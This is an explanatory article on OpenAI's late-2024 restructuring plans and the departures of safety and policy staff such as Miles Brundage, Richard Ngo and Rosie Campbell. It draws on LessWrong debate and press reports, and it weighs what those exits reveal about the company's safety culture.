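# OpenAI's Safety Departures and Restructuring as Discussed on LessWrong, October to December 2024

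## How was OpenAI governed, and what was changing in late 2024?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people can. A charity had controlled OpenAI since its founding in 2015, but in the autumn of 2024 the company was planning to end that control. On 23 October, Miles Brundage, its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, announced that he was leaving to work on AI policy more independently. OpenAI dispersed his team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI.

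Much of the argument over these events took place on LessWrong, a public forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. A large part of the AI safety community posts essays there and debates them in the comments. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, writes about AI and money in his newsletter Obsolete. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long, opinionated round-ups of AI news for his own newsletter and reposts them on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka helps run the site. All three were outsiders to OpenAI, so they relied on public statements, press reports and what former employees were willing and free to tell them.

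### The charity and its company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders. Its board directs it and must use its assets for its charitable purpose, a duty that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce in OpenAI's case. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from opponents of the later restructuring, traces the choice of a nonprofit to the founders' fear that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, would build AGI first and be accountable to its shareholders for how it used the technology.

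By its own account, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash from donors, but in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, roughly seventy times as much (OpenAI, 2024). So in March of that year it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of the staff and take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019).

The nonprofit was the general partner, meaning it managed the limited partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on profits. They all signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes. The subsidiary's later operating agreement, quoted in a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain, also puts the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those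 who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. "Nonprofit control" means the power this structure gave the board to direct the business and to hire and fire the chief executive.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies, according to Not for Private Gain. In testimony to Congress in May 2023, Altman listed the features that he said kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission: nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority, the limits on profit, and the nonprofit's authority over AGI.

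OpenAI's profit cap limited its first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In an example from Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts the Review's podcast, called this "almost infinite return", which is a fair description for an ordinary company. But the cap mattered most if OpenAI succeeded, because OpenAI had said it expected in that case to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

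The LessWrong post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that the cap of 100 times an investment applied only to the first round, though accounts often give that figure for all investors. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits". The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that rise compounds, a cap doubles about every four years and grows sixfold in ten, so the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was already less secure than the phrase "capped-profit company" suggests.

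In 2024, OpenAI wanted to restructure as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Under the 2019 structure, the mission took priority over profit. Attorneys general can act against a charity's directors, but only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they strike the balance, and Not for Private Gain argues that shareholders have every financial reason to favor their own interests. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA centre on nonprofits, told Chicago Booth Review that a merely aspirational purpose is "good PR" and that the PBC form essentially gives a company permission to consider something besides profit.

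A company's status as a PBC doesn't determine who controls it. A nonprofit can control a PBC, as OpenAI's now does, although the plan in late 2024 was different. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has appointed every director of the new PBC since the October 2025 restructuring, while holding only 26% of the shares.

### November 2023

The board used its power once, on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The remaining directors were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Brundage, then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire him. Sutskever, McCauley and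 Toner left the board, and OpenAI's message confirming Altman's return named a new board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

The evidence that Altman's dismissal was a conflict between safety and profit, as some of the press described it, is weaker than many assume. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI released, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board had an interest in findings that would calm the dispute, and the public saw only a summary. Still, the summary is not simply a defence of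 Altman, since the firm also accepted that the old board's statement accurately described its reasons.

Investors and safety writers drew opposite lessons from those five days. To investors, directors who owed them no duty had nearly wrecked the company. A guest contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* suggests that even the friendlier new board made investors nervous because it was still legally obliged to put humanity first, though he calls this the part he is least sure of. Safety writers saw that the board had used its most important power and the staff had reversed the result within a week. Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, called the board "toothless" on the podcast. Both readings can be right, since a power that works badly in practice may still frighten someone with billions at stake.

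### May to September 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do", and Brockman said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Five people familiar with the team's work backed Leike's claim about computing power to Fortune (2024).

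OpenAI's exit agreements became public the same week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign his, risking the loss of equity worth most of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported the terms. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreements barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, and anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares already earned).

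Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, which included the words "this is on me". Piper followed up with company documents containing clawback terms and Altman's signature. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI apologised, promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from the clause, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a former employee's silence before that date.

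In July OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. This is weaker evidence than a resignation, because OpenAI told CNBC (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*) that he would still do core safety work. Altman called Madry's new project very important and named two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, to run preparedness in the meantime (NDTV, *OpenAI Assigns New Project To AI Safety Leader Madry In Revamp*, 2024). By late August Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that roughly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

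### September to December 2024

The conversion, meaning the plan to turn the business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control, became public in stages.

- 13 September: Hays (2024), in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change*, reports that Altman expects the change the following year.
- 25 September: Reuters reports the plan itself. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigns the same day, as do the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a research vice-president, Barret Zoph.
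- 2 October: OpenAI announces that it has raised $6.6 billion.
- 23 October: Brundage announces his departure.
- November: Weng and the governance researcher Richard Ngo leave. At the end of the month Rosie Campbell, from Brundage's former team, announces that she is going too.
- 27 December: OpenAI publishes its plan.

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) cited unnamed sources who described a planned for-profit benefit corporation outside the nonprofit board's control, in which the nonprofit would keep a minority stake. The sources added that OpenAI was trying to remove the cap on investors' returns and that Altman, who had held no equity, would receive some. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (2024) reported that Altman soon told staff that talk of a giant stake, rumoured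 to be 7%, was wrong.

Murati had briefly served as interim chief executive during the 2023 dispute, and her resignation on the day of the Reuters report invited people to connect her exit to the conversion. Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*, guessed that investors would prefer leaders who had no association with the attempt to remove Altman. Neither Murati nor Altman tied the exits to the conversion in their statements. Murati said only that she wanted time for her own exploration, and Altman said that she, McGrew and Zoph had decided independently of one another.

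The October funding round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, on the condition that the company leave its nonprofit structure. Chan Loui told Chicago Booth Review that OpenAI originally had two years to restructure. Some press accounts said investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI missed the deadline, while others said the investment would turn into debt. Either way, by the time Brundage resigned, OpenAI had already taken $6.6 billion that it could have to repay if the nonprofit stayed in charge on the old terms.

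On 27 December, OpenAI said its for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's two main reasons were that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The 2019 documents had intended to restrict the board in this way.

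The statement confirmed the loss of nonprofit control that Reuters had reported. It mentioned the profit cap only in describing the 2019 structure and did not say what would happen to it, although the term "ordinary shares" suggested it would be removed. Fortune (2024) judged that both the limit on returns and the special treatment of AGI were likely to change. The statement also did not explain how votes in the new company would be divided. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that this was one of the gaps that Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, publicly raised almost immediately.

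## What did Miles Brundage say when he left, and what happened to his team?

On 23 October 2024, Brundage published *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, a long set of questions and answers about his career, his reasons for leaving and the policy work he wanted to do next. In it, he described advising OpenAI's executives and board as "essentially my dream job". The essay doesn't mention the conversion, which he criticised in public two months later. He also published a shorter message to his colleagues, which Lovely reprinted in a LessWrong post, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*.

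Brundage still worked at OpenAI when he wrote both texts. Altman and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, were among the 29 people he thanked for comments on drafts of the essay. The texts are therefore good evidence of the reasons he was willing to give, but much weaker evidence that these were his only reasons.

### Why he left

Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI. He joined the policy team as a research scientist and later ran policy research before taking the AGI readiness job. He credited his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

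Brundage's first reason for leaving was that he had no time for research he thought important, some of which he believed would have more effect if he did it outside the industry. Publishing had also become difficult, because OpenAI was now so prominent that people examined everything it put out from many angles. He hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's publication review, but he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy. Still, he felt the constraints had "become too much". Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported this as a complaint that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research. That goes a little further than Brundage's essay, in which he never quite says that the rules themselves had tightened.

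He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board where he saw gaps in OpenAI's preparations, and he thought he could do more from outside to help the rest of the world prepare. He declined to say which reason mattered most.

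Meyer guessed at another reason: senior hires had gradually taken over parts of Brundage's job, and losing the economics team may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage had not responded to a request for comment.

### Ready, and on track to be ready

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean, roughly, ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single threshold, and his team had been working on a scale of levels instead. He also distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI.

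Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

That judgement was about October 2024. Brundage left open whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time. He said the answer depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed organisations' incentives, how AI capabilities progressed and how difficult safety turned out to be, among other things. OpenAI had far more influence over its own culture than over the other factors, and Brundage called recent additions to its board steps in the right direction.

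CNBC's report, republished as NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*, quoted the verdict without that distinction. Brundage did not predict that OpenAI would fail to prepare in time, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

### His advice to staff and governments

Despite that verdict, Brundage thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should consider it. He reasoned that employees made most of the decisions at frontier labs because few were determined by regulation, and that each product launch set a precedent. He especially encouraged work on safety and security, but he also saw value in people building products or new capabilities and using their influence to make them safer. He thought policy research was more often worth doing elsewhere.

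In his message to colleagues, Brundage urged them to speak up. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns, and he took this to mean that they saw serious downsides to doing so. He believed people almost always overestimate those downsides. He wrote that staff had an obligation to say how OpenAI could do better, even when it was hard, and that they should be kind about it. He also warned that the company had limited time to improve its culture and processes, and that its decisions about using models internally would become increasingly important. The essay's line about being excited to see OpenAI "ramp up investment in safety culture" seems more cautious in light of that warning.

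Much of the essay is about government. Brundage argued that companies won't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, because a company bears only part of the harm its systems might cause. Regulation can bring a company's interests closer to society's. Competition makes the problem worse, because each company suspects that its rivals will cut corners, has no way to check, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. Even a rival's sincere promise doesn't help much if nobody can verify it or be sure it will last. Brundage said he wasn't singling out OpenAI, and he accepted that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but he doubted that they would be enough for risks that are new, ambiguous, widely spread or very unlikely but catastrophic.

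Brundage wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly so that the government would have more capacity to think clearly about AI. He wanted the same for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, so that it could find out what happens to advanced chips after they leave the country. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems that could pose catastrophic risks. That left little time to build new institutions, so he was particularly interested in what governments could do under existing law, including the EU's AI Act.

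On China, Brundage disagreed with those who wanted democracies to race against autocracies. He thought a zero-sum attitude would increase the risk of corner-cutting on safety, an attack on Taiwan (which is central to the supply of AI chips), and other very bad outcomes. He considered it very likely that Western countries would stay well ahead, but he thought autocratic countries had enough computing hardware and room for better algorithms to build very sophisticated systems, so a Western lead wouldn't remove the danger. He wanted researchers, companies and governments to find ways of assuring other countries that Western AI didn't threaten their safety or the stability of their regimes.

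One objection is that a government could accept such assurances and keep racing in secret. Brundage knew that many people would find his view naive, and replied that countries have often needed to cooperate to manage catastrophic risks. That shows cooperation is possible, but not that it would work for AI. He acknowledged that in arms control, states struggle to prove they are complying without giving away secrets. He hoped to work on the same problem for AI companies, and it later became the main focus of his career.

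### Where the team went

According to Brundage, OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team. The economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin and until recently part of the team, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The other staff went to various teams, which Brundage didn't name. He was helping Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI, transfer some of the projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building.

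So OpenAI kept at least some of the team's work and, at first, its staff, though Rosie Campbell left within weeks. But it lost a group devoted to advising its leaders on readiness. The essay doesn't say who decided to break up the team or why its projects couldn't continue under a new head.

OpenAI's reply, which was entirely about Brundage, didn't explain this either. In the statement carried by NBC DFW, a spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision and was deeply grateful for his contributions. The spokesperson added that independent research would let him have an impact "on a wider scale" and that OpenAI was excited to learn from it.

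OpenAI also offered to support his new work with funding, early access to models and credits for running them through its API, and assured him that it wouldn't ask to review his research before publication. Brundage appreciated the offer but hadn't accepted it, because doing so could compromise his independence or appear to.

The Mission Alignment team was less than a month old when Brundage resigned. Altman had announced it on 25 September, the day Murati resigned. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

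Mission Alignment probably never fully replaced Brundage's team. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI formed it to help explain the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and also to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. In October 2025, Achiam and Kwon presented the company's restructuring to members of the OpenAI Forum, and OpenAI published a write-up of the conversation. That appearance fits the team's role of explaining, which is quite different from telling the board where the company is unprepared.

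Achiam announced in July 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, after nearly nine years. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described his departure as part of an exodus of safety staff and the futurist job as a nominal post with no power to review products before launch. Achiam gave no specific reason, but said he had thought about leaving for a long time and could probably pursue the mission outside a frontier lab too, since the whole world now knew about AI's potential. 吕 also reported that, according to OpenAI, the former members of Mission Alignment were still doing similar work.

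### Brundage after OpenAI

Brundage's warnings soon became more urgent. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he published *Time's Up for AI Policy*, which argued that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. The post said that frontier companies' confidence rested on public evidence rather than secret insight. Brundage now put security first, arguing that a government can't control a technology if it can't stop people from stealing or leaking the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. He also wanted comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, but the United States still had no federal regulation of AI in January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

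He was also more willing to criticise OpenAI by name. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Brundage accused the company of "rewriting history" in its blog post on safety, which discussed the 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model. Brundage had worked on OpenAI's policy team at the time.

His other writing that year developed the essay's themes. In an April article with Grace Werner, Brundage argued that countries must balance competition with cooperation because no one can monopolise AGI. In May he called for more attention to AI companies' overall safety practices, not just the properties of individual systems. A model can pass its tests even if the company that built it has poor security or ignores staff warnings.

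Brundage brought these ideas together in the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that he co-founded in 2025 and formally launched on 15 January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. Under his definition in *The Launch of AVERI*, outsiders with secure access to confidential information check a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against a standard. Such audits address the problem in his resignation essay because, if rivals can trust an auditor's findings, they no longer have to guess who is cutting corners, and no company has to publish trade secrets.

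Brundage told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts on safety: "They kind of write their own rules." He and more than 30 co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in a paper. Level 1 resembles the limited-access outside testing that labs already pay for. Level 4 would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

Brundage thinks people can support audits whether or not they fear catastrophe, since electrical goods already get more outside scrutiny than AI does. He also argued that scrutiny of a technology usually either jumps after an accident kills many people or grows slowly over decades. The evidence for that pattern is thin, because it comes from asking several AI systems to score the history of different technologies, and he told readers not to take the details too seriously.

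AVERI is mainly a think tank. It plans some pilot audits, but it wants accounting firms, testing companies and startups to do most of the auditing. According to Kahn, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, out of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of operations. Brundage listed no frontier AI companies among its donors, although some current and former employees of such companies gave money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have offered API credits. This arrangement is more independent than the one OpenAI proposed in 2024, but at least one donor has a commercial interest in audits. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and could use audits to check whether its customers meet the standards it writes.

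The plan has practical difficulties too. Few people understand both the technology and its governance, and the companies they would audit can offer them far more money. Brundage suggested mixed teams of accountants, cybersecurity testers, safety researchers and academics. He also worried that auditors might produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. He proposed a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

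In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and returned to the case for auditing whole organisations. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko wrote that independent auditors had become a key part of plans to control frontier AI by September 2026, but that the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

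## What did the departures show about OpenAI's safety culture?

An organisation's safety culture consists of the habits, incentives and lines of authority that determine how it treats safety concerns when acting on them means giving something up. Outsiders can see little of this directly, so in late 2024 writers on LessWrong tried to infer OpenAI's safety culture from who was leaving, when, and what they wrote as they left.

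### Lovely's reading of the exit

In a post from The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely described Brundage as one of the last of OpenAI's old guard in safety and governance, and called his departure "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead".

Brundage left weeks after the first reports of the conversion, and Lovely found it hard not to connect the two. Lovely had stronger evidence in what Brundage wrote in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. Brundage said the plan had worried him at first, because the company's nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He came round after seeing how many steps OpenAI had taken to stay centred on its mission, and how many colleagues had raised the same concern. By October 2024 OpenAI was planning to undo some of those steps, and many of those colleagues had left. It's reasonable to infer that Brundage disliked the conversion,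 and he confirmed this in December, but that doesn't establish that he left because of it.

Lovely also took Brundage's remark about publishing constraints to mean that OpenAI policed his work too harshly, and compared this with Altman's reported attempt to push Toner off the board over a paper she had co-written. Brundage did not go that far, but Kokotajlo, another former employee, had made a similar complaint two months earlier. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. The publication limits are therefore the best supported of Lovely's grounds. However, Brundage and Kokotajlo both worked on governance, where a paper is most likely to embarrass the company, so technical researchers may have had an easier time publishing.

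Lovely's claim that executives weren't listening is much weaker. It came from a Twitter user called renormalized, who noticed that Brundage said he had already told the executives and board a fair amount about OpenAI's gaps. The user reasoned that Brundage would surely have new things to say in future, so he must have seen that nobody was acting on his earlier advice. But an adviser can have plenty left to say and still expect another year of advice to achieve less than a year of public research.

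Brundage's resignation essay was friendly. Lovely allowed that Brundage might have had few complaints, but also suggested that a worried insider could have a strategic reason to stay polite. Criticising an employer in public puts pressure on it and may make regulation more likely, but it also scares off other safety-minded people who might have joined. If the leadership will never change, deterring them does no harm, because they wouldn't have made a difference anyway. If it might change, their absence could do a lot of harm. As indirect evidence, Lovely cited Brundage's remark that employees, not regulators, make many of the decisions at frontier labs.

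The hypothesis is coherent, but it fits poorly with the rest of the post. An insider stays polite for this reason only if he thinks the company can still be influenced, so Brundage had little reason to protect OpenAI's recruiting if he had concluded that the executives weren't listening and the old OpenAI was dead. A contented employee would also have written a polite essay, so the politeness isn't evidence of trouble. Brundage's sharper criticism after he left gives the hypothesis some support, although by then OpenAI had also given him new things to criticise.

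### Did Brundage leave first, or did the team lose its place first?

Mowshowitz was more ambivalent. In his weekly round-up he called Brundage's essay thoughtful, worried that OpenAI badly needed his voice, and said he was excited to see what Brundage would do next. He struggled to see why Brundage would advise people to consider working at OpenAI but leave what looked like one of the best jobs there for improving things. Mowshowitz suggested an explanation, which was that Brundage seemed to think technical safety work belongs inside the labs but the policy work he cared about most was better done outside. If so, Brundage's advice is consistent with his leaving, and we can infer little from it about how he rated OpenAI's culture.

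A week later Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the AGI Readiness team after Brundage left, and that Brundage might have made a mistake by leaving. A commenter asked whether anyone knew that events had happened in that order, and thought it likely that Brundage left because OpenAI had already decided to disband, disempower or ignore the team.

Some evidence supports the commenter's version. Meyer reported that some of Brundage's near-term policy research had already gone to two senior hires, Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, and that his job had narrowed to superhuman AGI alone. Brundage's message to colleagues also described the economics group as part of his team "until recently", which suggests that OpenAI had moved it, or decided to move it, before his announcement. However, Brundage himself said that leaving was his choice and a difficult one.

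The public record shows where some of the work went and that Brundage announced his departure and the team's split on the same day. It doesn't show when he gave notice or when someone decided to split the team, the two dates that would settle the dispute. Brundage and OpenAI may also have worked out both changes together, in which case neither simple explanation is right.

Whether OpenAI sidelined the team before or after Brundage resigned, it decided that it could do without a separate group whose job was to tell it how unprepared it was. If it sidelined the team first, its leaders had already made a judgement about the value of the work. If Brundage resigned first, they could have appointed a successor but chose to disperse his staff. The order therefore matters less than the argument suggests. Because the company made this decision itself, it is better evidence about the company than Brundage's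 resignation.

Outsiders also got basic facts wrong. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's round-ups earlier that October mistook Achiam, the new head of Mission Alignment, for the new head of alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Based on this mistake, the commenter theorized that OpenAI's previous appointees had taken the job seriously, concluded that the company's safety policy was suicidal and fled, so it had now picked someone who already dismissed the risks. The commenter predicted that Achiam would either come to take the job seriously and leave within a year or so, or stay and repeat the party line. The commenter soon noticed the error and told readers to disregard the comment.

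The correction was admirable, but the theory already had a problem, because Achiam's leaving and his staying would both have confirmed it. The same confusion persisted in 2026, when The Next Web called Mission Alignment the successor to the Superalignment team, although the two teams did quite different jobs.

### How many people left?

Lovely also looked up four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI were still there, though he warned that he might have counted some people twice. Over four or five years, that works out to roughly a third of the remaining group leaving each year. Lovely said that five years is an eternity for a startup and that the figure didn't mean much on its own.

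He put more weight on how people had left. A 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2 had seven authors. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had left to start Anthropic, reportedly after trying to push Altman out over safety concerns, though Anthropic disputes that account. A fourth, Sutskever, had voted to fire Altman. These exits are unusual, but the three Anthropic founders left as a group over one dispute, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

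During the 2023 crisis, OpenAI employees rallied behind the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Lovely observed that a year later those people were "mostly different", because the staff had grown from about 770 to 1,700. That growth doesn't show that many people left, since 55% of the 1,700 would have been new even if nobody had.

Most of the employees who signed the letter supporting Altman were still at OpenAI in September 2024. For Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, a data company checked public employment records for 702 signers and found that only 41, about 6%, had changed employers by then. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since people are slow to update their profiles. The sample also excludes employees who didn't sign, including some of the best-known people who left.

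Lovely wrote that, according to Fortune, more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within a few months. The figure in Fortune's headline was nearly half, and Nolan (2025) repeated that wording in a later Fortune article. The count came from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that of about 30 people working on AGI safety "there are only about 16 left". That makes about 14 departures, or 47%. Lovely may have taken 16 as the number who had left, which would give 53%, but this is only a guess.

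The difference between 47% and 53% hardly matters because both figures are Kokotajlo's rounded estimates. He had quit in protest, and he decided who counted as AGI safety staff. Still, rounding can't explain the gap between the departure rate of these staff and that of everyone else. At the rate Sherwood News found, about two of the 30 would have left. Goldman named eight people besides Sutskever and Leike, and those eight alone would be 27% of the group, more than four times the rate among the letter's signatories.

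Safety staff were leaving much faster than their colleagues, but the reasons can't be determined from the count alone. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though Goldman noted that Kokotajlo couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI had also just dissolved the team that many of the safety staff worked on, and rivals such as Anthropic were keen to hire them. Some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

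### The exits that followed

Lilian Weng, the vice-president of research and safety, resigned in early November. Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned the following week. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work would "benefit the world long-term". He also said he had really enjoyed his time there. Data Center Dynamics reported that he was following Brundage in leaving, and that he said there was no single main reason for his decision.

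Rosie Campbell announced her exit at the end of the month. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety processes for OpenAI's API and later worked closely with Brundage; PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes her as the former leader of the Policy Frontiers team. Her message to colleagues is more useful than Brundage's for judging the culture because she tied her departure to events inside the company. She wrote that after Brundage left and the team dissolved, she couldn't see a place to continue her kind of work, which included testing for dangerous capabilities and researching whether AI systems might be sentient. She was also unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture. She reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to "build AGI", and said she was grateful that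 OpenAI had supported such neglected research for as long as it did.

In early 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether the departing staff had left in protest. One thought that only one or two of the safety staff who had quit leading labs did so to protest poor safety policies. Another counted about six, including Brundage, who had used their exits to criticize OpenAI's attitude to risk. The first replied that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason for leaving. The second conceded this about Brundage's statement but thought his later blogging made the connection clear, while admitting that this involved some guesswork.

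A former employee, evidently Ngo, then joined the discussion and said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in his leaving but bad safety policies had not, a distinction both sides had missed. He thought it was really hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt, and said that safety people, himself included, had often pushed for ones that were mostly for show. Someone can lose confidence in a company's leaders without having a particular test or rule in mind, so to an outsider an exit like his is a sign of distrust between leaders and staff, but not proof that the company was skipping safety work.

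### What several departures are worth as evidence

Brundage, Ngo and Campbell left within six weeks of one another. They had worked together closely, and both Ngo and Campbell mentioned Brundage's exit when they announced their own.

Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI's safety culture is equally likely to be poor or sound, and that a departure like Brundage's is 1.5 times as likely if the culture is poor. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of a poor culture by 1.5 for each independent departure of this kind. One departure raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. Three raise them to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4:1, a probability of 77%.

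Now suppose that the second and third people left because the first did, and would have done the same at a company with a sound safety culture. Their exits are then no evidence of a poor culture, and its probability stays at 60%. If each was slightly more likely to follow him out of a poor culture than a sound one, say 1.1 times as likely, the probability rises to 64%.

Nobody has measured these ratios, but the example shows how a long list of names can look like much stronger evidence than it is, particularly when a company dissolves a team and its members then gradually leave.

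It also leaves out what people said and what the company did, which can be better evidence than the departures themselves. Meyer cited sources who said that staff got just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Campbell gave another example in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her to testify in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to NeuronFeed, she said the company was "very research-focused" when she joined and became more focused on products. She also said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That is a specific failure of a safety process, described in court, although Microsoft released the model and Campbell was a witness for OpenAI's opponent. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but the case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't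 settle whether she described the culture accurately.

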